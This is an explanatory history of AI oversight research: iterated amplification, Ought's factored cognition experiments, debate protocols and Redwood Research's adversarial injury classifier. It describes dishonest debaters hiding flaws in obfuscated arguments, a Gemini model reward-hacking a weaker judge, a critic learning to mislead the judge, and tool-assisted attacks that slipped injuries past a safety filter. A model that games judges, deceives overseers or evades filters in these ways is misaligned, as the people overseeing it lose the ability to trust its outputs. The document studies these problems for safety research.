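In the second round, the question is where four doors lead from room 1. She asks one copy of the model where two doors lead from room 1, and it answers "room 7". She asks another copy where two doors lead from room 7, and it answers "room 6". This is correct, though she never followed four doors herself. Developers then train the model to answer "room 6" directly. A third round would extend this to eight doors, and a fifth to 32.

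In the actual experiments, the model trained continuously rather than in separate rounds, using answers from a combined system that was always slightly better than the model alone. A second model learned to imitate how the person split questions and combined answers, so she did not have to answer every training question. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses a compact notation for the same idea. Amp(M) is a human answering a question with access to a model M, and the method repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). Many of the 11 proposals used the framework, so it was still influential two years after the 2018 paper.

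The method is attractive for safety because nobody has to write down a goal. At every level, the goal comes from the person's judgement about which subquestions matter and how to weigh the answers. After enough rounds, the model should approximate what an enormous team of copies of that person would conclude. But mistakes also build up. If the model gets 5% of two-door questions wrong, the combined system will get nearly 10% of four-door questions wrong, and the next model will learn from those answers.

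### The assumption about splitting up work

Christiano and colleagues stated explicitly that the method rests on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy. They argued that this is a modest requirement because even a 10% improvement gives the model something to learn from, so the copies need not work efficiently. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no office politics. Human organisations often outperform individuals even without these advantages.

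Ought studied a more demanding idea, which it called factored cognition. Ought (2018) described it as dividing the thinking behind a hard question into "small, mostly context-free pieces" that people can supervise without knowing the big picture. Amplification needs something close to this to go far beyond human ability, because the whole problem will eventually be too large for the person to take in.

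The door question splits perfectly because whoever answers the second half needs to know only the starting room. Planning a transit system is harder to split. The cost of a station depends on the route, the route depends on who will use it, and a person pricing the station may not realise that moving it 200 metres would solve somebody else's problem. Yudkowsky objected early on that amplification hides the hard part of alignment in the interactions between the copies.

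### OpenAI's tests on toy problems

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with exact answers. In each, the model received a large set of facts and had to answer questions about them.

| Task | Example of a question | Times the experiment consulted the "expert" |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated permutation | Where does this item end up after 40 shuffles? | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | What is x, if x depends on y and z? | 6,000 |
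| Linked groups | What label does this item's group carry? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from s to t? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all entries matching this pattern add up to? | 10,000 |

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" compared amplification with ordinary training on the correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only thousands of examples of how to split a question. This is a good result because the method is meant for cases where no correct answers are available.

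However, the "expert" in these experiments was a hand-written program. The researchers chose problems that they already knew how to divide, so success showed that training was stable but did not test the key assumption. They wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks" and left that question to future work, some of which Ought was already attempting.

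### Ought's tests with people

Ought planned to test with human participants whether factored cognition works, and to automate their roles once models were good enough. At first, participants split up a task, delegated the parts and assembled the results. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), any interesting task turned out to need an extremely large tree of subtasks. In March 2019, Ought therefore switched to having participants split up the work of checking an answer, which is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku.

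In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music review said about an album, but could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it each gave an answer, one honest and the other false but plausible. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question started a smaller version of the same exercise, with a new judge choosing between two new answers. The experts could lie about anything except quotations from the text. The set-up closely resembles debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

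After some months, Ought reported that it had not yet shown that this worked reliably. It had hoped that players would discover good strategies by trying to win, but many strategies exploited the rules or suited only music reviews. Even skilled participants made avoidable mistakes, so Ought planned to give each piece of work to several people and let them vote. The trees also grew too large again. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments over more than two months without answering the original question.

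Ought then tried a simpler experiment with film reviews by Roger Ebert, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). A staff member read a review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. They supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, and someone else added quotations as rebuttals. Judges saw one step of the argument at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. If their combined estimate for any step was too low, the method rejected the whole claim.

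The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments. Precision in the table below is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| What the argument contained | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

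Splitting up the argument seems to have helped a little, but these figures overstate the benefit. Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, and separately for each row. Under two other rules it tried, precision for the most detailed arguments fell to 60%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. The comparison between the last two rows matters most for amplification, which depends on deeper trees doing better than shallow ones. Ought said that its results did not show whether those rows differed significantly.

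Some of the errors show how hard it is to judge a claim without context. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which fits teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. A reader of the full review could tell from scattered clues, such as one activist having graduated from college, but nobody could fit these clues into a 200-character rebuttal. Ought thought that better rebuttals and larger trees would fix many such cases, and it hoped eventually to use trees five levels deep to evaluate claims about whole collections of books.

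Ought reported this mixed result more thoroughly than is usual in the field. It released every argument, judgment and written explanation, and listed the experiment's flaws, including that its own employees had written the claims and that some participants had judged several steps of the same argument.

### Two endings without a verdict

Shlegeris, Amodei and Christiano, who wrote the 2018 paper, all left OpenAI. Shlegeris had left before it came out. Amodei left at the end of 2020 with a group of colleagues, most of whom went on to found Anthropic, and readers of the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* were soon wondering whether Christiano's team would follow. In April 2021, Christiano said that he was now working full time on a new nonprofit "focused on intent alignment research" (*Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano 2021). Jan Leike joined OpenAI at about this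 time to lead its alignment team, and later co-led its Superalignment team. He had proposed a related method at DeepMind, so he might have continued the work.

These announcements are about jobs, so they don't show an outsider whether OpenAI thought amplification was unsound, premature or just short of people. A similar announcement came much later, in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed Christiano to its board. In its notice, the Foundation said that he led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021 and credited him with "foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback", a method in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. The notice doesn't mention amplification. Short biographies leave things out, but this omission would be odd if the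 Foundation thought OpenAI's current methods had developed from amplification.

After the film review experiment, Ought took up forecasting and then began building Elicit, an assistant that finds academic papers and extracts information from them. In August 2022, its staff answered a question on the Effective Altruism Forum about why they were building a product instead of working directly on alignment. Their answer was the nearest thing to a post-mortem. When the early experiments failed, they wrote, it was hard to know whether they had picked too complicated a task or whether "the mechanism in fact didn't solve the problem at hand". The findings also seemed brittle and unlikely to hold in real use. Ought concluded that it would learn more with a product, because real users would determine which tasks mattered.

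This explanation is partial but useful. A newcomer can learn from it that choosing the task is about as hard as designing the method, and Ought called choosing the task an underrated obstacle in alignment research generally. But like MIRI's 2020 announcement, the explanation leaves open whether the idea or the execution was at fault. Ought's staff explained more clearly why they had abandoned Ergo, a software library for forecasters. Asked about it in the same discussion, they replied that software had turned out not to be the bottleneck, and they offered a few hours of advice to anyone whose successor project attracted five regular users.

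This may be partly because Ought did not think it had stopped. It introduced Elicit in that discussion as an implementation of factored cognition, and in 2022 it invited other alignment researchers to a "lab meeting" on using language models to break up reasoning tasks.

The work formally ended in September 2023, when Ought (2023) announced that Elicit had become a separate company with $9 million in funding and most of the former staff. The board, which included Christiano, expected Ought's operations to be minimal for the next few years and said they might resume if Elicit became profitable. Ought gave reasons for the spin-off, such as Elicit's need to raise money, but did not assess factored cognition.

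Around 2023, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on alignment, commented on the forum post *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020). He asked whether this was the last update on the experiments, what had happened, and what it implied about the viability of such schemes. Nobody had replied by September 2025. Ought had already given a partial answer on a different forum, in reply to a question about product strategy. If Dai could not find it after following the subject for years, a student would be unlikely to.

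Ought announced that it was winding down but only partly explained why the research had changed direction, and it retracted nothing. Its data and design are public, so outsiders can do more with its work than with MIRI's secret programme. In 2022, Ought found language models barely good enough to replace its paid participants. Models are now far more capable, so somebody could repeat the film review experiment with models as judges and much deeper trees to find out cheaply whether depth helps.

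### Is the idea still alive under other names?

Elicit is the strongest candidate for a continuation, since Ought described it as one. Ought's staff gave the example of asking whether a medical trial was double-blind. The system can split this into whether participants and researchers were blinded, then whether there was a placebo, and finally whether a particular paragraph mentions one. A model can answer the last question easily, and a person can check the answer. Ought argued that this is safer than training one large model on the final answer, because people can understand each part and no single process optimises all the parts together.

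Elicit keeps the splitting of questions into subquestions but drops the repeated training that was supposed to take a model beyond human ability. In amplification, developers discard the tree of subquestions once the new model has learned to answer directly, and the model may reach its answers in a completely different way. A user of Elicit can inspect the steps, but a user of a fully amplified model would have to trust that training had preserved whatever was good about them.

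OpenAI's closest successor came in 2021, when a team that included Leike and Christiano trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one remained. People could judge each small summary without reading the book. This was a real task that takes a person many hours, and decomposition was used to make it easier to supervise, which was the hope expressed in the 2018 paper. But the text was split by a fixed rule, so nobody had to work out which subquestions would help. The whole approach depends on that skill, and Ought's participants found it difficult.

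A later line of work gives feedback on the steps of a model's reasoning. Ought argued for this in 2022 under the slogan "supervise process, not outcomes", and named Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind as someone interested in factored cognition. Later that year, Uesato was first author of a study comparing feedback on steps with feedback on final answers in school maths. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had people mark individual steps in solutions to harder maths problems. There is some continuity of people and ideas with factored cognition, but this method doesn't test whether people can do useful work without context, because one model writes the entire solution and whoever marks a step can see the whole problem and everything the model has written so far.

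Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, are the most successful candidate. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a survey of active research agendas, introduces its remarks on OpenAI's o1 with the question "The revenge of factored cognition?" The survey gives no argument for the comparison, but it has some merit, because these models do better on hard problems by working through smaller steps. The survey also quotes a suggestion that developers might compress the results of long reasoning back into the basic model, which would closely resemble amplification's training step.

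The main difference is where the training signal comes from.

| Method | Who splits the task | What a worker on one part sees | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | A person, or a model imitating one | Mostly just that part | The combined answers of the person and the copies |
| Book summaries | A fixed rule | A passage and summaries of earlier ones | People's judgements of each summary |
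| Marking steps | The model | The whole problem and all earlier steps | People's marks for each step |
| Reasoning models | The model | Everything so far | Largely whether the final answer is right |

Christiano and colleagues compared their method with the one behind AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. AlphaZero searches for better moves than its network would choose immediately, then trains the network to choose them. They called the two methods very similar, with the key difference that AlphaZero has an external objective, winning the game, and amplification has none. Reasoning models resemble AlphaZero in this respect, because developers train them largely on maths and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers also train the chain of thought as a whole to produce a correct result, which is what Ought hoped to avoid. The success of reasoning models is therefore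 good evidence that working in steps makes models more capable, but weak evidence that people can supervise a model on questions with no answer key, which was the purpose of the agenda.

A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 goes further in *What just happened?*, a critical history from 2026. The researcher argues that OpenAI never absorbed amplification, because the method's theoretical merits "were immediately decoupled from the engineering work" that Christiano, Amodei and others were doing. That work was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which led to ChatGPT. The researcher adds that Christiano had defended amplification on the grounds that imitating people is safe, while the engineering papers added human feedback to improve performance.

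The history, part of a broader argument that alignment researchers helped speed up AI, overstates its case. Christiano and Amodei did run experiments on amplification, and OpenAI was still publishing work on decomposition in 2021. Its objection to human feedback is also weaker than it looks, because the 2018 paper already said that many applications would probably use the amplified system to define a reward rather than train a model to imitate it. But the history is right that the method OpenAI scaled up did not need amplification, since people can rate a chatbot's answer without splitting the question into parts.

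AI developers probably adopted the parts of the agenda that helped with tasks people or computers could already check. The remaining part was the claim that people can supervise work far beyond their own ability by dividing it into small pieces. Ought's published evidence on that claim covers arguments no more than two levels deep.

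## Debate as a way to supervise AI: a published obstacle and a return

Christiano also worked on debate, a closely related proposal in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a weaker judge. He and two OpenAI colleagues published it in 2018. OpenAI then tested it with human debaters, and in December 2020 its researchers described a dishonest strategy that they did not know how to beat. This could easily have ended the agenda, but people at DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and several universities designed new rules to deal with the strategy, and by 2026 DeepMind was training language models through debate.

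### How debate is meant to work

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described a simple game in which two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, and a person then picks as the winner the one that gave the most true and useful information. Developers train the model on the results of many such games so that it learns to give answers it can defend, and users of the finished model only need the answer.

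Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of disagreement, instead of listing everything about both places, until neither can change the judge's mind with another statement.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this holds for real judges, but they supported it with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They imagined a judge who works in polynomial time, roughly meaning that the judge's effort grows at a manageable rate as questions get longer. If a model gives this judge a solution to check, like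 a completed Sudoku, the judge can handle the class of problems called NP. With two perfect debaters, the judge can handle PSPACE, which covers every problem a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows why debate helps so much. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven.

1. Bob asks her to split the total. She says there are four from 0 to 7, which is true, and three from 8 to 15, which is false. Bob challenges the upper half.
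2. She says there is one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the numbers from 12 to 15.
3. She says there is one in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob challenges 14 and 15.
4. She has to name a prime and says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses.

With a million numbers, the debate would take about 20 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number. But Bob has to know which half to challenge in each round. In this example he knows because he can count the primes himself. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they always know.

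Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels. Given six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of digits correctly. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing which six pixels to reveal, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The dishonest player had to commit in advance to a particular false digit, and without this rule accuracy fell to 74.4%. The researchers assigned the honest and dishonest roles themselves, so the experiment tested whether the honest player would win but not whether a model would learn to be honest.

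### OpenAI's experiments with people

Language models could not yet debate well, so OpenAI used people in their place. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reported on this work from the second half of 2019. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued for different answers, one correct and one wrong, in front of a judge who found such problems confusing. One question was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts.

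The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. It chose this demanding target over a statistical comparison with a baseline because honesty ought to have a clear, systematic advantage. It also said in advance that a negative result would ideally be a clearly defined problem showing why debate cannot work for some class of questions, or at least a dishonest strategy that reliably wins.

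Dishonest debaters soon found ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules in response.

| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and changing the subject | Each round narrows to one disputed claim |
| Using vague words and choosing their meaning later | The opponent may question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate |
| Making true claims that mislead when taken together | Debaters may argue about which answer the claims support |
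| Returning to the same question forever | A debater pays part of their score to choose where the debate goes next |

Nobody can copy a person, so in some debates a teammate who had seen only the earlier part answered the questions instead. These fixes seemed to help, but by the end of 2019 the team was also worried about arguments too big for either debater to understand.

### A false claim in a thousand pieces

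A year later, Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* and wrote, "We don't have a fix". A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can find, even though both know it must be there.

One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime, although nobody had found its factors. Alice argues that it has no prime factors. She picks a large number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't reliably say which, because that would require being able to factor the number.

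Barnes and Christiano thought that a judge could probably learn to distrust this particular trick. But they gave a recipe that works for any false claim, F:

1. Alice picks a statement, A, that neither debater can confirm and that has about a 50% chance of being true. She claims that A is true, and that if A is true then so is F. Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. Bob can't tell which, because he doesn't know about A.
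2. She splits each claim in the same way, using new uncertain statements. She now has four claims, and exactly one is false.
3. She continues. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and 1,023 of them are true.

Bob can say only that each claim has about a 0.1% chance of being the false one. A judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find it true.

The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can look the same. Barnes and Christiano published less than half of an honest argument about a physics problem, and that part already had around 30 claims. Judges would often have had to be at least 99% confident about a single step. A dishonest opponent can say that such an argument must contain an error somewhere, just as an honest opponent would say of an obfuscated argument.

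This undermines the original hope. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, people can trust an argument only when checking random parts of it would expose a flaw. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough to stay correct despite a few errors. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

The conclusion was stronger than the evidence for it. The researchers said they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, but the set was small. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the hidden flaws, the researchers replied that they had not tested this systematically and would be excited if somebody did. Irving and others had raised the general problem years before. The new observation was that people could often exploit it in ordinary language.

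Still, this negative result is unusually useful because an outsider can follow the recipe and see why it works. The update included sample arguments, the rules the team had tried and the reason for each rule. Its record of the experiments was less complete. One reader asked for the full set of questions and arguments, and two others found that linked documents were private.

The update is also relevant to iterated amplification. When someone asked about this, one of the researchers replied that the equivalent problem is a set of subquestions that includes some the model can't answer, and that a post would follow soon. A later reader couldn't find the post and asked whether this problem was the main reason interest in amplification had declined.

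### Did OpenAI announce an end?

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano wrote that machine learning experiments or theory would probably be a better way to investigate the next questions than more human debates. They were thinking about "learning the prior", a method meant to help people trust what a model has learned from data. Debate handles this kind of knowledge badly because it checks step-by-step reasoning. This amounts to an explanation for ending the human experiments, but *Debate update* did not say that OpenAI was giving up debate as a research agenda.

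It is hard to say when the rest of the work on debate ended. In April 2021 Barnes discussed debate on the podcast AXRP (2021), which introduced her as a researcher at OpenAI. That same month Christiano announced his new nonprofit. Barnes later founded METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Irving had moved to DeepMind. In 2022 an OpenAI team that included two people from the debate project trained models to write critiques of summaries, so that human readers would notice more mistakes. This is close to a debate with a single turn, so part of the work probably continued under a different name.

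### New rules

Irving continued to work on debate at DeepMind. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proposed rules under which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power. The debaters write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, so any flaw must appear in one of the steps, and a person may then need to judge only one of them. But debate had been appealing because nobody would need to write out the entire argument. Under the new rules, a model defending a piece of software would have to document how and why every part of it works, and for hard problems the full argument may be far too long for even an AI system to produce.

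Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to splitting claims into parts. They cite Barnes's 2020 account as the source of the problem, and their solution is to have Bob estimate how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

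This defeats the recipe above. When Alice claims that A is true and that A implies F, Bob can give each claim a 50% chance. Alice doesn't know whether A is true either, so she can't point to an estimate that is wrong, and she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average without using much more computing power than Alice.

But some honest arguments now lose too. Suppose Alice has a correct argument made of 1,024 true claims, all of them essential. Bob can say each claim is 99.9% likely to be true. If the errors are independent, the whole argument then has only about a 36% chance of being right, and Alice would struggle to show that 99.9% should have been 100%. The protocol therefore works only for questions with at least one "stable" argument, whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. Without one, the protocol rejects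 the conclusion even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety.

According to a footnote in the July 2026 version, an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. The footnote explains how the two definitions differ and says that the last three of the six authors found and fixed the mistake. This was a small, explicit retraction that repaired a claim without ending the work.

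Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving worked on the protocol, had already begun to build on it. In May 2025 they sketched a safety case (a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use) based on debate. They cited the 2020 problem and listed avoiding obfuscated arguments as a requirement. To meet that requirement, they relied on the new protocol, which was still unpublished, and therefore on the stability assumption. They also assumed that human judgments would reward correct answers reliably enough.

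*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) simplified the rules and strengthened the guarantee. Bob may now object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he is right, she loses. Otherwise he picks one of her claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim.

Suppose both sides agree that a statistical assumption is justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. Bob has about a one in four chance of finding one of those by checking a single paper at random. But if Alice says that only 50 papers qualify, a single bad one would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules therefore let him win immediately by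 objecting that her argument is too sensitive.

If the argument has three levels and Bob has a one in four chance at each, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. Running the debate 300 times would catch it about 99% of the time. Checking everything at the bottom level would mean looking at almost a million claims.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box, which it can question but not look inside. Barnes and Christiano had said in 2020 that people could trust only those arguments whose flaws they would find by checking at random. Under the new rules, Bob does check at random, and the rules exclude arguments for which this would fail. The theorists have defined the limits of the problem precisely and found an efficient method within them, but they haven't recovered the original promise of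 PSPACE.

### Experiments with language models

Researchers have separately tested whether debate helps human judges. Experiments with human debaters in 2022 found no significant improvement. In 2023 a group at New York University hired skilled debaters and compared debate with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for a single answer and the judge can ask questions. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy.

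In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue about stories that the judge could not read. Debate raised the accuracy of weaker models acting as judges from 48% to 76%, and of human judges from 60% to 88%. Later that year Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, but it did not reliably beat letting the judge answer alone, except where the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Consultancy is a fairly easy baseline to beat. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the consultant in these experiments had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

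We can't learn much about obfuscated arguments from any of this. When the dispute is about a story, an honest debater can usually find and quote the relevant passage, but the physics debates were harder because there was no passage to quote.

The most important result of 2026 is about training, the purpose of the original proposal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. This is called reward hacking. In the debate version, a second copy of the model critiqued each solution before the judge decided.

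| How the model was trained | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| The judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| A program checks the answer | 77.3% |

A gain of two percentage points is small, but the model trained with debate also kept its accuracy as training continued. That matters more in practice, because when a task has no answer key, developers can't tell when to stop training.

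Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the critic wrote in bold and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject solutions for what it called catastrophic flaws. Without a word limit, the critic fooled the judge and accuracy collapsed, so the team limited critiques to 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't mind if the critic lies, since developers keep only the model's ability to write solutions, but they worry that the limit may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. Another group that ran similar experiments in 2026 also found that solutions improved while the critic learned to mislead the judge.

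This setup did not seriously test obfuscation either, because the judge read a complete solution and one short critique. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, came closer by training language models on the prover-estimator game itself, using long texts and verifiable answers. The result was discouraging, even though Guan and Hou had carefully matched the rewards to the theory. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, was more positive, finding that debate does better than consultancy once the judge is above a certain level of ability. These results suggest that debate can help a judge who is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but whether it still helps when the gap is very large remains open.

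### Did publishing the obstacle help?

The history of debate looks like good evidence that researchers should explain their failures. Barnes and Christiano described a problem precisely, and later papers, including one with "Avoiding Obfuscation" in its title, set out to solve it. Li and colleagues call the problem a major obstacle and describe the history of debate theory largely as a series of attempts to get around it. If Barnes and Christiano had reported only that honest debaters did not win often enough, a mathematician would have had nothing to work on.

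But the return could equally well be due to the people involved. Irving co-wrote the 2018 proposal, worked on the human experiments, commented on drafts of the 2020 update, and co-wrote the 2023 and 2025 protocols. He had known about the general problem for years, so he might have done much the same work even if Barnes and Christiano had published nothing.

Interest in debate never depended on one team. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes work based on the 2018 proposal and a newer agenda from New York University and Anthropic. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic traces that agenda to the 2018 paper and to related work by Barnes, Irving and others. Language models that could argue fluently became available after 2018, which made debate much easier to study.

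The best evidence that publication mattered is the work of people who had no part in OpenAI's project. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun corrected the 2025 theorem, then produced the stronger 2026 protocol with Brown-Cohen, without Irving as an author. They could do this because the problem was stated in a form that complexity theorists could work on. But they joined the work through a paper that Irving had co-written, so his involvement may have mattered as much as the published account of the problem.

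Amplification offers a rough comparison. It faced a version of the same obstacle, but readers got only a short comment about it, and the promised post was always hard to find, if it appeared at all. No comparable series of repairs followed. But amplification also lost its main advocate to other work, while debate kept Irving. At most, the comparison suggests that work on debate continued because of people like Irving, and that so much of it went into this particular problem because the obstacle was published.

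### The 2026 argument over "abandoned" ideas

In 2026 someone on LessWrong asked which alignment ideas researchers had more or less abandoned, and listed some examples. These included impact measures, which had been part of MIRI's machine learning agenda, and market making, a method related to debate. In market making, one model predicts what a person will end up believing, and another looks for information that would change the person's mind. A reader asked whether the list was meant to show ideas that people had been right to abandon. The poster meant only that people seemed to have abandoned them.

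One commenter objected that market making was no more abandoned than "any other sophisticated scalable oversight approach like amplification or debate", and said that all of these techniques are hard to get to work. Another person added an idealised version of amplification to the list of abandoned ideas. Others argued that some of the ideas had returned by accident. For example, developers often penalise a model for straying too far from its original behaviour. This resembles an old proposal for limiting how hard an AI system optimises, but developers started doing it because the model's text otherwise became incoherent.

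This disagreement is partly about what "abandoned" means. If it means that nobody is working on an idea, debate has not been abandoned. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists several debate papers from that year, and DeepMind's team plans to continue its training experiments on tasks without clear answers. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* also says there has been substantial work on using AI assistance to improve oversight and asks for more, though the list doesn't show what Anthropic itself works on.

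The commenter had a better case for treating the three proposals alike if "abandoned" means that nobody relies on an idea because nobody has made it work well enough. DeepMind's August 2026 result weakens the case for calling debate abandoned in this sense, at least in maths. Market making is harder to classify because, as the poster conceded, it had only ever been one post.

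## Redwood Research's injury classifier: authors who corrected their own claim

The researchers who repaired the 2025 debate theorem noted the correction in a footnote. Redwood Research, an AI alignment nonprofit, had corrected itself much more visibly in September 2022. It said it had given a misleading impression of its attempt to build a filter that would almost never let a story-writing model describe an injury. This case comes closest to a retraction in the strict sense, because the authors publicly took back a claim about their own results. They did not abandon the method then, although Redwood later moved to other work.

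### Why fictional injuries?

Developers mostly train AI systems to do well on average, but a good average is not enough if a system could do irreversible harm with a single action. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) call the stricter goal high-stakes reliability, which means avoiding even one catastrophic failure while a system is in use. People might closely examine tens of thousands of outputs during training, but they can't check the hundreds of millions that a popular system could produce afterwards.

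Ordinary training is poorly suited to this goal because a rare failure may never appear in the training examples. In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs that fool the model. Developers train the model on those inputs, then repeat the search on the retrained model. If the searches cover enough of the dangerous inputs, the model should stop failing.

Paul Christiano proposed the project, and Redwood began work in August 2021. Its system was given three sentences of fan fiction and had to write a fourth in which no one was injured. The choice of injuries was arbitrary but had practical advantages. People without special training could recognise a failure, and small models could do the task reasonably well. Injury was also hard to reduce to a rule. For example, "sliced" strongly suggests injury near a word like "sword", but not near "bread".

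Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* explained to general readers why the project was appealing. Researchers had argued for years, mostly as philosophy, about whether an AI would grasp a category's boundaries after a few examples or only with great effort, and now they could test the question by experiment.

### Building the filter and attacking it

One model wrote candidate sentences, and a second model, the classifier, estimated how likely each was to contain a new injury. The system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold and tried again. Redwood first trained the classifier on about 166,000 passages that people had labelled, then added examples from three kinds of attack.

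| Attack | How it worked | Examples added |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier scored below 5% | 1,492 |
| Paraphrase | GPT-3 reworded the contractors' examples | 12,514 |
| With a tool | Software highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the score | 4,904 |

People labelled all of these too, since a reworded injury is not always an injury any more.

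For the final tests, the team set the threshold at about 0.2%, so the filter let a sentence through only if the classifier's estimated probability of harm was below that. The filter rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but this hardly affected the quality of the writing. Raters preferred the filtered stories about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

Ziegler and colleagues then tested the classifier on about 100,000 randomly chosen passages, and timed contractors as they tried to fool it.

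| Test | Before adversarial training | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to fool it by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to fool it with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training made no measurable difference to ordinary failures. The threshold was so strict that the classifier caught nearly every injury even without adversarial training, and in the whole test the worst version missed only one more than the best, three instead of two.

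Deliberate attacks became harder, but the improvement was small compared with the original aim of a system that, as far as Redwood could tell, never produced an injury. One contractor using the tool, at 26 minutes per failure, could still find about 90 failures in a 40-hour week.

### What Redwood took back

Redwood first presented these results in a post in May 2022. On 17 September Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, said that post's tone had been too positive and wrote, "We regret giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished." Redwood also put a notice at the top of the original post.

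He also reported that Nate Thomas had since used the rewriting tool to produce, in about 40 minutes, a scene in which two lovers admire a garden until "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The sentence continues with a meaningless list that includes patrol vehicles and nighttime spying. The classifier gave the scene a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to pass the filter.

The classifier had also failed to learn from the attacks. The team tested it on tool-assisted examples it had not trained on, most of which contained injuries. It passed more than 99% of them as harmless, even when it was set to flag any example it rated as more likely than not to contain an injury.

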